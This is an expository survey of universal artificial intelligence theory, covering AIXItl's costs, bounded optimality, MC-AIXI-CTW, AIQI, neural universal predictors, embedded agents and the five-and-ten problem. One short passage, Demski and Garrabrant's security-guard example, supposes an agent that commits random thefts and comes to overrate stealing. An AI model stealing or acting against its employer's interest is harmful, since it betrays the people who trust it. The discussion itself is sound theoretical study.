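Hutter's theorem is that AIXI*tl* is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program within the limits *l* and *t* that has a proof, of at most *l_P* bits, that it never overrates itself. "Effectively" means that the theorem compares the programs' own estimates. These are never too high, so the guarantee is meaningful, but AIXI*tl* can still lose the program that would have earned 9. Hutter thinks that beyond a certain complexity no policy can produce good outputs without some justification, but he accepts that the justification might not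 translate into a provable number. Some programs may never overrate themselves but have no short proof of it, or none at all. Every program also has to be able to continue a strategy that another one began, which can be hard. For example, taking over someone else's chess game halfway is usually very difficult.

AIXI*tl* takes time of about *t*·2ˡ per round, and checking the proofs beforehand takes time of the order of *l_P*²·2^(*l_P*). Hutter expects AIXI*tl* to approach AIXI as *t*, *l* and *l_P* grow, though he does not prove it. He also says that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments. Another limitation is conceptual, since no program that AIXI*tl* runs has time to simulate a world with AIXI*tl* in it.

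### What the universe could afford

If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, programs of that length. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. The estimate is based on the speed of light, the gravitational constant, Planck's constant and the age of the universe. If the universe had done nothing but run AIXI*tl*, it would have executed one step of one program in every 10¹⁸¹. Those 10¹²⁰ operations would cover a single step of every program of up to about 398 bits, or 50 characters. Checking proofs would take even more computation, because Hutter expects them to be much longer than the programs. If they are 10,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ strings to check before the agent does anything.

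Energy sets another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release heat of at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Erasing turns two possible states of the memory into one, which lowers its entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. If AIXI*tl* erased one bit for each of its 10³⁰¹ programs, it would release about 3 × 10²⁸⁰ joules, while the Sun will give off roughly 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing, so a machine that keeps enough of a record to run backwards can in principle avoid it. The Heating Up game from the first section applies to any real machine that does erase, because every erased bit warms the box however good the chip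 is.

Better hardware will not help much, because making a computer a thousand times faster only lets AIXI*tl* consider programs that are ten bits longer. Any useful approximation has to avoid going through the programs one by one.

### The best program for a given machine

AIXI*tl* matches rivals that use *t* steps, but it uses about 2ˡ times as many itself. A different program with that much time might do better. Hutter would have preferred an agent at least as good as every program with its own running time, and he suspects that no such agent exists. For one particular machine in one particular kind of environment, however, a best program does exist, since the machine can hold only finitely many. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that AI should aim for this program. They call the property bounded optimality:

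$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in P_M}V(\mathrm{Agent}(p,M),E,U)$$

*M* is the machine and *P_M* is the set of programs it can run. Agent(*p*, *M*) is the behaviour that results when *M* runs *p*, including any delays. *E* is the environment or class of environments, *U* assigns a utility to what happens there, and *V* is the expected utility. The formula scores software and hardware together, which avoids the mistake Bennett calls computational dualism.

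Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with an automated mail sorter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine can run one of three programs to read the postcode on each letter. The quick program takes 0.2 seconds and is right 70% of the time, the medium one takes 0.6 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the careful one takes 1.5 seconds and is right 99% of the time. If each letter must be processed within one second, the medium program is the best choice. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program is the best choice.

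Now suppose that half the letters, unpredictably, allow only 0.5 seconds. The medium program never finishes in time for these, so it sorts only 45% of all letters correctly. The quick program sorts 70% correctly. A third program runs the quick program first, then the medium one, and uses the latest answer. It sorts 70% of the letters with the short deadline correctly and 90% of the others, for an average of 80%. This is the best program for the machine, even though it spends 0.2 seconds on an answer that it often discards.

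AIXI's definition specifies the best action after each history. When sorting mail, that action is always to send the letter to the right bin, but knowing this doesn't help a machine that cannot read the postcode in time. Bounded optimality instead specifies the best program to install on a given machine. A program can make mistakes and still be optimal, provided that no other program for the same machine would do better on average. Bounded optimality also treats thinking as a drawback to be weighed like any other, which AIXI's equation cannot express.

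The designer now searches for the program once, instead of the agent searching in every round. In general the search is just as large, because a machine with room for 1,000 bits of program has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs. Comparing them also requires an accurate description of the environment. The mail sorter is an easy case because running a less accurate reader after a more accurate one never helps, so with ten readers the designer has at most 1,024 sequences to compare. Russell and Subramanian identify a class of architectures for which finding the best configuration is efficient.

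They also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program has if it matches the best program on all sufficiently hard problems once its machine is faster by some constant factor. This allows one program to handle unknown deadlines by running a version of itself designed for a deadline of one second, then two, then four, and so on. Whenever the deadline comes, the last completed run took at least about a quarter of the time elapsed, so a machine four times as fast makes up the loss. Other constant factors, such as the 2ˡ in AIXI*tl*, can be much harder to make up.

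The guarantee here is exact, but it lacks AIXI's universality because it applies only to one machine and one specified kind of environment. Russell and Subramanian were unsure whether their description of AI as the study of bounded optimality would last.

The computer scientist Pei Wang goes further by defining intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has a fixed processing capacity, new tasks can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines, and nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past. By this definition AIXI is not intelligent, because its resources are unlimited. A mail sorter whose designer found the ideal program and froze it is not intelligent either, because it does not adapt. Wang's definition describes the situation of a real machine better than AIXI's does, but it specifies no optimum,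 so there is no theorem about how close a given system comes to one.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Engineers can keep the structure of AIXI's equation and, without searching for the best program, replace each computationally demanding part with one that needs less computation. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) did this in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* and described the result as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the sum over all programs with context tree weighting. It replaces the full tree of future actions and responses with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random.

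Context tree weighting predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. Its hypotheses are trees that specify how many of those bits to use. One tree might distinguish three situations: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 10, or the last two bits were 00. For each situation, the tree counts the zeros and ones that came next. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is 0.875 after three ones and no zeros.

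Small trees start with more weight, as short programs do in the Solomonoff prior. Each tree has a code, with a 1 wherever the tree branches on the bit one step further back and a 0 wherever it stops. If the maximum depth is three, the tree with three situations has the five-bit code 10100, so its initial weight is 2⁻⁵, or 1/32.

A program can average over all the trees in this class without going through them one by one, which would take time of the order of 2 to the power 2ᴰ for a maximum depth of *D*. The prior puts half the weight at each point on stopping and half on looking further back, so the average at each point follows from the averages at the two points below it. A new bit changes the counts along only one path through the tree, so the update takes a number of steps proportional to *D*. To use the method in an agent, Veness and colleagues write actions, observations and rewards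 as bits. The trees use the action bits as context but do not predict them.

The planning half has a similar problem. With four actions, two possible responses and 12 steps of lookahead, the full tree has 8¹², or about 69 billion, branches. The tree search grows a small part of it by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the present, follow the branches already in the tree until reaching its edge.
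2. Add a new node there.
3. From the new node, choose random actions and let the model supply the responses until the lookahead is used up.
4. Add the total reward to the running average at every node along the way.

In step 1, the search picks the action with the highest sum of average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a bonus that favors actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is *C*√(log *T*/*n*), where *T* counts the visits to the node, *n* counts the times the search tried this action there, and *C* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *C* is 1 and, after 100 visits, one action has an average of 0.6 from 90 tries and another has 0.5 from 10. The bonuses are about 0.23 and 0.68, so the search next tries the action with the lower average. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

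The agent has weaker versions of some of AIXI's guarantees. As the number of simulated futures grows, the search's estimates converge to the values that full planning with the same model would give. The total squared error of the agent's predictions is also bounded, as it is for AIXI. For any tree, the bound is the length of the tree's code times ln 2, plus a term for how badly the tree fits the environment, including while it is still learning its probabilities, so the agent predicts well if some tree fits well. In principle, it also explores as AIXI does, because it too plans with a mixture of models.

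The approximation loses AIXI's universality. For example, a very short program can perfectly predict a sequence with a 1 at every hundredth place and zeros everywhere else, but a tree of depth 32 cannot, because it predicts from only the last 32 bits. In 68 of every 100 places those bits are all zeros, and a 1 follows in just one of the 68. The best the tree can do in those places is to predict a 1 with probability 1/68, and more data cannot improve on this. A shorter account of the same work, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), states that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". This is true of the agent's form, which accepts any task written as actions, observations and rewards, but it overstates what the agent can learn.

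Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results on a range of tasks with chance and hidden information, all of them small even for the time. The tasks included rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a three-card version of poker, finding a goal on a four-by-four grid, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only part of the maze. The work showed that AIXI could motivate a practical algorithm, which had been an open question, but it did not lead to a series of ever stronger agents.

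### Predicting reward without a model of the world

Some recent work extends AIXI rather than shrinking it. For example, *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) rewrites the definition for quantum information. Work on model-free agents, which learn directly which actions lead to reward, is more relevant to building agents. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, but AIXI and the other earlier agents with optimality proofs all maintained a model of the environment. Whether a model-free agent could be optimal across general environments was a long-standing open problem, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) answers with an agent called AIQI.

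AIQI predicts its own return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less. In each round, it predicts the return that would follow each available action and takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. It does not simulate the environment or plan. Its predictor is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, as in AIXI, but the hypotheses are about returns rather than environments.

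If a return covers the next *H* rewards, its value is unknown until *H* rounds have passed. The most recent returns are therefore always missing from the record, which complicates learning. Kim and Lee solve this by using *N* separate predictors, with *N* at least as large as *H*. Each predictor handles only the returns at every *N*th round, so all the earlier returns it needs are complete by the time it has to make a prediction.

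They prove that, for any ε chosen in advance, strict enough settings ensure with probability 1 that the gap between AIQI's expected return and the best possible one eventually falls to ε or less. For ε = 0.1 and rewards that lose 10% of their weight per round, their conditions require random actions at most once in 1,000 rounds, returns recorded in at least 1,000 grades, a horizon of at least 66 rounds, and at least 104 predictors. In one respect the guarantee is stronger than AIXI's, because AIQI never stops exploring. A deterministic agent such as AIXI may stop exploring too early, so no deterministic agent can meet this guarantee in every environment if ε is below 1/4.

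The test does not penalize past accidents, though, because it compares the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position. An agent that has explored its way into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Exploring at random makes such accidents more likely.

AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn the best policy from watching a worse one. Kim and Lee's counterexample is a game in which a player makes several moves and then gets a reward. Starting with any move other than 1 gives a safe reward, say 0.2. Playing 1 every time gives a reward of 1. Starting with 1 and then playing anything else gives nothing. Suppose that the agent's record comes from a player who, after starting with 1, keeps playing 1 to the end only one time in ten. The average reward after a first move of 1 is then 0.1. AIQI learns this average, so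 it prefers the safe 0.2 for as long as that player supplies the data. AIXI has a world model, which separates what the moves do from what the player tended to do next, so it learns the rules of the game from the same record and plays 1 every time.

AIQI is not a program either. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the predictor's hypotheses include the true distribution of AIQI's returns. But those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the predictor. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device from the theory of agents that reason about themselves. They use the same proof method to repair Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that learns a model of its own behaviour as well as of its environment. The original optimality proof relied on assumptions they consider unjustified, which they replace by adding random exploration and accepting a shortfall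 of ε.

To build an agent that runs, Kim and Lee use context trees as the predictors. They compare the result, AIQI-CTW, with the older MC-AIXI-CTW on the rock-paper-scissors, poker and grid tasks, running each experiment eight times. For a given amount of computing time, AIQI-CTW collected more reward on all three, mainly because it does not have to search before every move. This is a fair result about speed, but the conditions did not favour MC-AIXI-CTW. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee cut its training short and, in the grid task, allowed it only 40 simulated futures per decision. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation.

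The theorem does not explain AIQI-CTW's performance. Its proof needs more predictors than the horizon requires, but the experiments used no more than that, with between 2 and 12 predictors and 9 or 13 grades of return. Context trees of limited depth also do not guarantee a grain of truth. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, AIQI-CTW loses the property that made the ideal agent interesting.

### Neural networks as universal predictors

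Context trees take little computation because they can represent few kinds of pattern. A neural network can represent far more, and training it on the right data could bring it closer to Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose a network is trained to predict sequences from a random source, and is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each symbol. It minimises its expected penalty by reproducing the source's probabilities. For example, if the source runs programs made of random bits, and a 3-bit program prints AB while a 4-bit program prints AC, then AB appears twice as often as AC. A well-trained network that sees A will therefore predict B with probability 2/3, even though it was never given the program lengths. If the source runs all programs with the weights of the Solomonoff prior, a perfectly trained network is Solomonoff's predictor.

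Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, did this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs on universal machines and trained several kinds of network on the output, including transformers, the type behind today's language models. They concluded that such data is valuable for training and can give networks general strategies for prediction. This moves most of the computation for AIXI's sum into training, after which each prediction takes a fixed and moderate amount.

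A network is guaranteed to match the source only if it is large enough, has seen enough data and has reached the best possible setting of its weights. No real network meets these conditions exactly, and nobody has a useful bound on how far a particular one falls short. The source is also imperfect, because programs that run too long must be stopped.

Language models learn from human text instead of the output of random programs, and researchers disagree about whether they also approximate Solomonoff's predictor. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue that language models do, starting from the fact that computable functions can approximate the Solomonoff prior ever more closely. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they do not, and that self-improvement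 is not near unless systems learn to synthesise symbolic models.

The digits of π look random to a predictor that only counts patterns, so it needs about 3.3 bits for every digit. A short program prints them all, so Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of mistakes and then predicts every digit correctly. Testing a language model on π would prove little, because its training text contains both the digits and the formulas for computing them. A better test would use the output of short programs that nobody has published, and compare the model's errors with each program's length.

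The strict form of the claim is false for any single network with fixed weights. Take a string of random bits longer than the network's context window and repeat it endlessly. By the time the second copy begins, the start of the first has left the window, so the network does no better than chance on any copy. Solomonoff's predictor needs to learn the string only about once and then predicts the repeats. The claim could still hold in a weaker sense, if larger networks with longer context windows came ever closer to the ideal. Proving that would put language models in the same position as the limit-computable versions of AIXI, because the proof would establish what the sequence of networks converges to, but not how close any one of them is. A model that can write and run its own programs escapes the counterexample by storing the string in a file, but then the whole system, including the programs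 it chooses to try, must be compared with Solomonoff's predictor.

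## Agents whose program is run by the world they act on

A mail sorter with the best possible program for its machine still runs on a private computer. It receives letters only as input, and they cannot rewrite its code. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in three steps. First, the agent chooses its own next program within a budget. Then the world may change that program. Finally, the world also runs the program, so the agent no longer has a separate computer.

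### Giving up the private computer

Orseau and Ring begin by combining the Legg-Hutter measure with bounded optimality. In each round, a policy outputs an action and the agent's policy for the next round. It has a fixed number of computation steps, and a fixed number of bits for its code and working memory together. If it exceeds these limits, default values replace its output. The agent has no other memory, so it can remember an observation only by writing it into its next policy. It scores well by acting well and by choosing good future versions of itself. The best policy by this definition is a program that fits the budget, but no program can work out which one it is.

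The second step moves the agent's code and memory into the world. The agent now only proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy the agent will actually have. The environment might return the proposal unchanged, write a new observation into it, add a faster routine from an engineer, or scramble it. The model no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read anything in the proposal and write anything into the reply. An outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the policy.

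An agent of this kind can in principle predict that engineers will upgrade its code, which AIXI and AIXI*tl* cannot. But no such agent can have a guarantee that covers every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that checks for its code and gives it a reward of 0 in every round, while giving every other agent 1. Hutter's environments cannot do this because they respond only to actions.

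Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a companion paper in which Orseau and Ring conclude that an agent cannot always be certain whether the environment has altered its memory. They also construct an environment where every deterministic agent gets no reward, while an agent that chooses at random among four actions gets an average reward of 1/4. Hibbard suggests keeping a small secure memory with keys for checking the rest of the memory. This would help a real machine, but it brings back a small Cartesian boundary around the keys.

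In the third step, the environment runs the policy as well. The agent's proposal and the environment's reply are now both results of the world's own dynamics, so Orseau and Ring merge them. Only a sequence of agent states remains, and the definition becomes

$$\pi^{*}:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

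- π₁ is the initial program, which the designers install. They choose it from the set Π with the superscript *l̃*, which contains every program of at most *l̃* bits, and π\* is the best choice.
- πₜ is the state of the agent at step *t*, and Π is the set of all possible states. The subscript "<*t*" stands for all the states before step *t*, and "1:*t*" includes step *t* as well.
- ρ is the probability that the world produces the state πₜ after the earlier ones. It covers both the running of the agent's program and anything else that happens to the agent.
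- *u* is the utility function, which rates the history so far between 0 and 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step *t*. The weights add up to 1, so the total stays finite.
- *V* is the expected weighted utility from that point on. It appears again inside the bracket, where it covers the steps after *t*.

AIXI's equation has a "max" for every future action. This definition has only one, over the initial program, because the world computes everything the agent does afterwards. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices. They add that the programmers are also part of the world.

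The time limit from the first step is no longer necessary, since the world's speed determines how much the agent can compute. The later states do not need a size limit either, because a growing program has to use memory that the world contains, and growth that the world cannot support has zero probability under ρ. The initial program still needs a size limit, because the designers choose it before the world has computed anything. Without one, the best choice might be infinitely long, such as a table with an answer for every situation. Orseau and Ring interpret this limit, *l̃*, as the number of bits that programmers are willing to use. Hibbard notes that a finite world would make even this limit unnecessary.

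### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life. The initial program is a square of cells, so 100 bits let the designers fill a ten-by-ten block. The cells around it may be in any state. The utility is 1 while a particular pattern in the agent, its "heart", is intact and 0 once it is destroyed. Gliders from outside may be able to destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives for the largest expected number of steps.

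Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten steps count equally, so each has a weight of 0.1. The designers assign probability 0.5 to no glider coming, 0.3 to one coming from the north-west, and 0.2 to one coming from the south-east. Either glider would destroy an unprotected heart after three steps, so an unprotected heart scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A seven-cell pattern called an eater absorbs gliders that arrive on a particular path. A heart with an eater on its north-west side scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. If *l̃* is too small to hold both patterns, the unprotected heart may be the best available. If *l̃* is very large, the best square might contain a machine that detects gliders and responds to them. The definition compares every possible pattern, and even a ten-by-ten block has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of them.

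The optimal agent does not have to represent its goal. The eater contains nothing about hearts or survival, and the utility function may exist only in the designers' calculation. The agent also does not have to stay where the designers put it. Once the game begins, the line between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear, and Orseau and Ring suggest treating the later states as a window onto whatever part of the world affects the utility. The window can cover the whole grid, so a heart that moves away like a glider still counts, but the theorem of Lewandowski and colleagues applies to a region that stays in place.

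The same flexibility allows a utility function that counts the black squares on the entire grid, and then nothing after the first step identifies one part of the grid as the agent. Orseau and Ring list "what is an agent?" and "what does it mean for an agent to live and to die?" among the questions their framework makes it possible to discuss, but they do not answer them.

### The Heating Up game in numbers

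The score now applies to a program in a world rather than to a policy, and the Heating Up game shows why this matters. Soares sets the reward at 1 for taking a single prize, 10 for cracking the box open and 0 for overheating. To crack the box, the agent has to reverse a hash by finding the input that a scrambling function turned into a given output.

Suppose the box has a million possible codes, that testing one code releases a thousandth of a joule, and that the box destroys its prizes if the agent gives off more than 100 watts. One program tests all the codes in a second, while another runs the same tests over 1,000 seconds.

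| Program | Action | Heat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | take one prize | almost none | 1 |
| Fast search | crack the box | 1,000 watts | 0 |
| Slow search | crack the box | 1 watt | 10 |

The two searching programs compute the same function from observations to actions, so they have the same policy and the same Legg-Hutter score. Their running time does not distinguish them either, because an environment in Hutter's sense does not change until the agent acts.

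In Orseau and Ring's equation, π₁ is the program itself, so ρ can assign the two programs different futures. With a utility of 0.1 per prize, the three programs in the table score 0.1, 0 and 1. The designers may also be unsure about the thermometer. If they think even the slow search will overheat with probability *q*, its expected number of prizes is 10(1 − *q*), so they should still prefer it to taking one prize when *q* is below 0.9.

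A better choice of inputs and outputs could solve this if the engineer knows in advance that heat matters. The machine could have a sensor for its own temperature and a control for its own speed. "Compute slowly" would then be an action, and an ordinary environment could respond to it. But another box might respond to the machine's noise, its power consumption or the text of its program, and each would need its own channel. AIXI*tl* would also need more than a sensor, since it runs every program on its list in every round regardless of what it observes.

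### AIXI*tl* inside a robot

Soares had already argued in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* that AIXI*tl* loses its advantage over other programs once it is built into the world. One of his examples is an earlier, two-player version of the Heating Up game. A robot gets 2 if it and its partner cooperate, 3 if it exploits a cooperating partner, and 1 if the partner defects. Exploiting takes a lot of computation, which heats the robot, so a cautious partner defects whenever the robot heats up. A trivial program that always cooperates gets 2, but AIXI*tl* gets 1 because it heats up while deciding whether to cooperate.

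His main example takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can inspect one another's programs. Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega is willing to trade, but does not want to simulate Rob to find out whether he will keep his side of the bargain. Instead, it checks that the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a simple program that visibly commits him to dropping his cargo. A short handwritten program can put such a program there and win the $100. AIXI*tl* cannot, because its actions determine only what goes into the output register, while the rest of the memory contains AIXI*tl* itself. More training does not help, and even the uncomputable AIXI would fail.

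Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One was that the winning program has an unfair advantage because its author knew the rules. If AIXI*tl* could overwrite its own code, it would probably replace itself with something useless before it had learned them. The other was that a robot could let AIXI*tl* write a complete program, run that program to the end, and then reload AIXI*tl* from backup. Soares replied that a useful variant of AIXI*tl* probably exists, but it makes more sense to study self-modification in a model designed for it.

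The backup scheme shows that a machine running AIXI*tl* can rewrite its code, but AIXI*tl* would have no control over the backup and would not plan for the possibility of losing it. Soares says that AIXI*tl* would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code, because it assumes it will keep acting as AIXI*tl*. This is a little too strong, because an environment program can stop responding to the agent's actions after an accident, so an agent of this type can represent losing control. But nothing it observes before its first accident gives it much reason to expect that loss, and afterwards it may no longer be able to learn.

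### Five dollars or ten

Agents that can take their own physical form into account face a different problem. Soares points out that to score a machine in the Heating Up game, we have to know what it "could have done", but a deterministic machine in a deterministic world does only one thing. AIXI avoids this problem because its model of the environment is a program that accepts any action as input, so AIXI can feed in each action and compare the results. A model of a world that contains the agent has no such input, because the rest of that world already determines the agent's action.

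Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulty using the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. To find the value of taking the $10, it would normally calculate the probability of each result given that action. This means dividing by the probability of the action, which is zero, so the answer is 0/0.

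An agent that uses logical proof instead of probability can fail in a more surprising way. Suppose it spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though we would expect it to take the $10. The reason is the statement S, "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

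1. Suppose that there is a proof of S. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's formal system can prove this.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. So there is a proof of S.
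6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent never proves anything false. S is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and more thinking does not correct it.

The agent could instead search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that gives a value for each bill. It takes the $10, because the ordinary proof is very short in such a simple world. But if we replace the world with a more complicated program that gives the same results, the ordinary proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes in length, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

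Uncertainty does not reliably prevent this mistake either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the mistake when it reasons about that case. An agent might also know that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly because it imagines doing so with damaged circuits, whatever the path on the right is like.

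Trying each action occasionally at random works better, as long as the agent cannot predict when it will do so. After enough similar games, it learns that taking the $10 yields $10. But it learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft but would not hire an agent that steals as a policy, so the random thefts would make stealing look better to the agent than it is.

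### The view from outside

A programmer can avoid this trouble with the five-and-ten problem by writing one program that takes the $5 and another that takes the $10, then seeing which ends up with more money. Orseau and Ring's definition does this for every program and every world. They acknowledge that an embedded agent affects the world by computing, so an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions must also predict its own calculation. Their definition avoids this circle by scoring each program by what the world does with it and selecting the one with the highest score. The selected program may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works best.

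Demski and Garrabrant object that this requires a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and places an agent in it, while a real agent has to reason from inside. They also argue that anyone who can consider plugging different agents into a problem has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole for it, and that making this division is most of the work. In the equation, π₁ marks the hole. The division is reasonable when engineers choose a program for a robot, since they can usually treat their own decision as open, but it does not help the robot make its own decisions. If the robot designs a successor, it is both the designer and part of the world that ρ describes. It may then be able to predict which successor it will choose, and the five-and-ten problem returns.

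Even the engineers need values for ρ, which the definition does not provide. Soares objects that ρ already has to contain the engineers' beliefs about the environment, so the model does little to explain how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Hibbard admires the framework's generality but does not consider it the basis of a solution, because it gives no way to calculate ρ. AIXI starts from the Solomonoff prior and updates it on observations, whereas this framework no longer treats observations as a separate category. Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which they describe as the universe in which we live. They also accept that for narrow AI their framework might be a step back from bounded optimality, since it hides the exchange of actions and observations that engineers want to reason about.

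Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that the model seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. This is a fair criticism of the equation on its own, because almost any claim about which program is best depends on ρ, and a designer with the wrong ρ will install the wrong program. The equation is more useful as a precise statement of the problem, to which others can add assumptions, as Benja Fallenstein and Soares did when they used it to study agents that act on proofs.

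In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2017) tries to supply ρ itself. He treats each state πₜ as a complete description of a mind at one moment, and assumes that a universal computer running a random program prints the whole sequence of states. This gives simple sequences more weight, as in the Solomonoff prior. He then updates only on the fact that the agent's present state occurs somewhere in the sequence. Because the agent does not know where, Leuenberger gives more weight to positions that a short program can specify.

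As a result, another state *b* counts towards the value of the present state *a* roughly in proportion to 2 to the power −K(*b* | *a*), where K(*b* | *a*) is the length of the shortest program that turns *a* into *b*. Leuenberger is mainly interested in questions such as what effects copying a mind would have, and he accepts that finding efficient approximations would require a new line of research.

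The formula has a more basic problem as a way to choose an initial program than the computation it requires. It measures how easily state B can be computed from state A, not how likely A is to bring about B. Suppose a designer stores a detailed description of a very happy mind in an agent's memory, and the agent never uses it. A short program could then extract that mind from the agent's state, so the agent would get a high score even though it does nothing to make such a mind exist. In the Heating Up game, a designer needs to know whether a program will trip the thermometer, and that depends on how the world runs the program.

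## Learning about a world that contains the learner

An agent inside the world has to work out ρ from its own observations. Soares calls this naturalized induction, which means learning about a universe that contains and computes the learner. AIXI learns by eliminating programs, which works only if its initial list includes a program that describes the true world.

### What realizability provides

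A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting weight and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each new observation. The learner's own forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses. Under realizability, the true environment μ has a starting weight *w*(μ) above zero, so the probability ξ that the learner gives to any run of data *x* satisfies

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

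Many of the guarantees in this field come from that inequality. It limits total prediction loss to an amount proportional to log(1/*w*(μ)). It also implies that the learner's forecast of the entire future converges to the true one with probability 1, by a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Both results allow the environment to keep changing and, as Meulemans and colleagues stress, to contain other agents that are still learning.

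Without realizability, more data may not help. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After five more heads than tails, the learner is 69 to 1 in favour of 70%. With a fair coin, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the learner becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and never settles.

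AIXI's list leaves out every world with AIXI in it, and adding such a world does not work, because an agent with a longer list is a different agent. Meulemans and colleagues describe the resulting loop with two players. Each has a list of policies that the other might follow and plays the best response to it. If Ann's best response is missing from Bob's list, we can add it. Bob's beliefs then change, and so does his best response, which may now be missing from Ann's list. Adding it changes Ann's best response, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best responses of agents who use that same list. Each player's beliefs would then contain a grain of truth about what the others will do. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that, in a repeated game, players with such beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy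 alone.

### A learner too small to include itself

Shortening the list of programs makes the problem worse. Soares considers a learner in the style of AIXI*tl*, which looks only at programs shorter than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn. The learner has to run these programs to compare them, so it takes more than *t* steps per turn itself. A program that simulates a world containing the learner must also perform those steps, so it exceeds the time limit and is not on the list. The learner therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. If *l* is 20 and *t* is 1,000, the learner runs up to about a million programs and needs about a billion steps per turn, so a faithful simulation of its world would take about a million times the limit. Raising *t* does not help, because the learner's running time rises in proportion.

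This is less of a problem when a crude model is enough. The learner can treat itself as a box that emits actions and predict the room around it with a short program, much as people plan their day without simulating their own brains. It is more of a problem when something in the world depends on the details of the learner's computation, such as a copy of it, a rival that reads its code, or the thermometer in the Heating Up game. Every program on the list may then be wrong about that part of the world, and the convergence theorems no longer apply. Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds it cannot compute.

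He lists three open questions about naturalized induction, which correspond to the three choices Solomonoff made in setting up his own problem.

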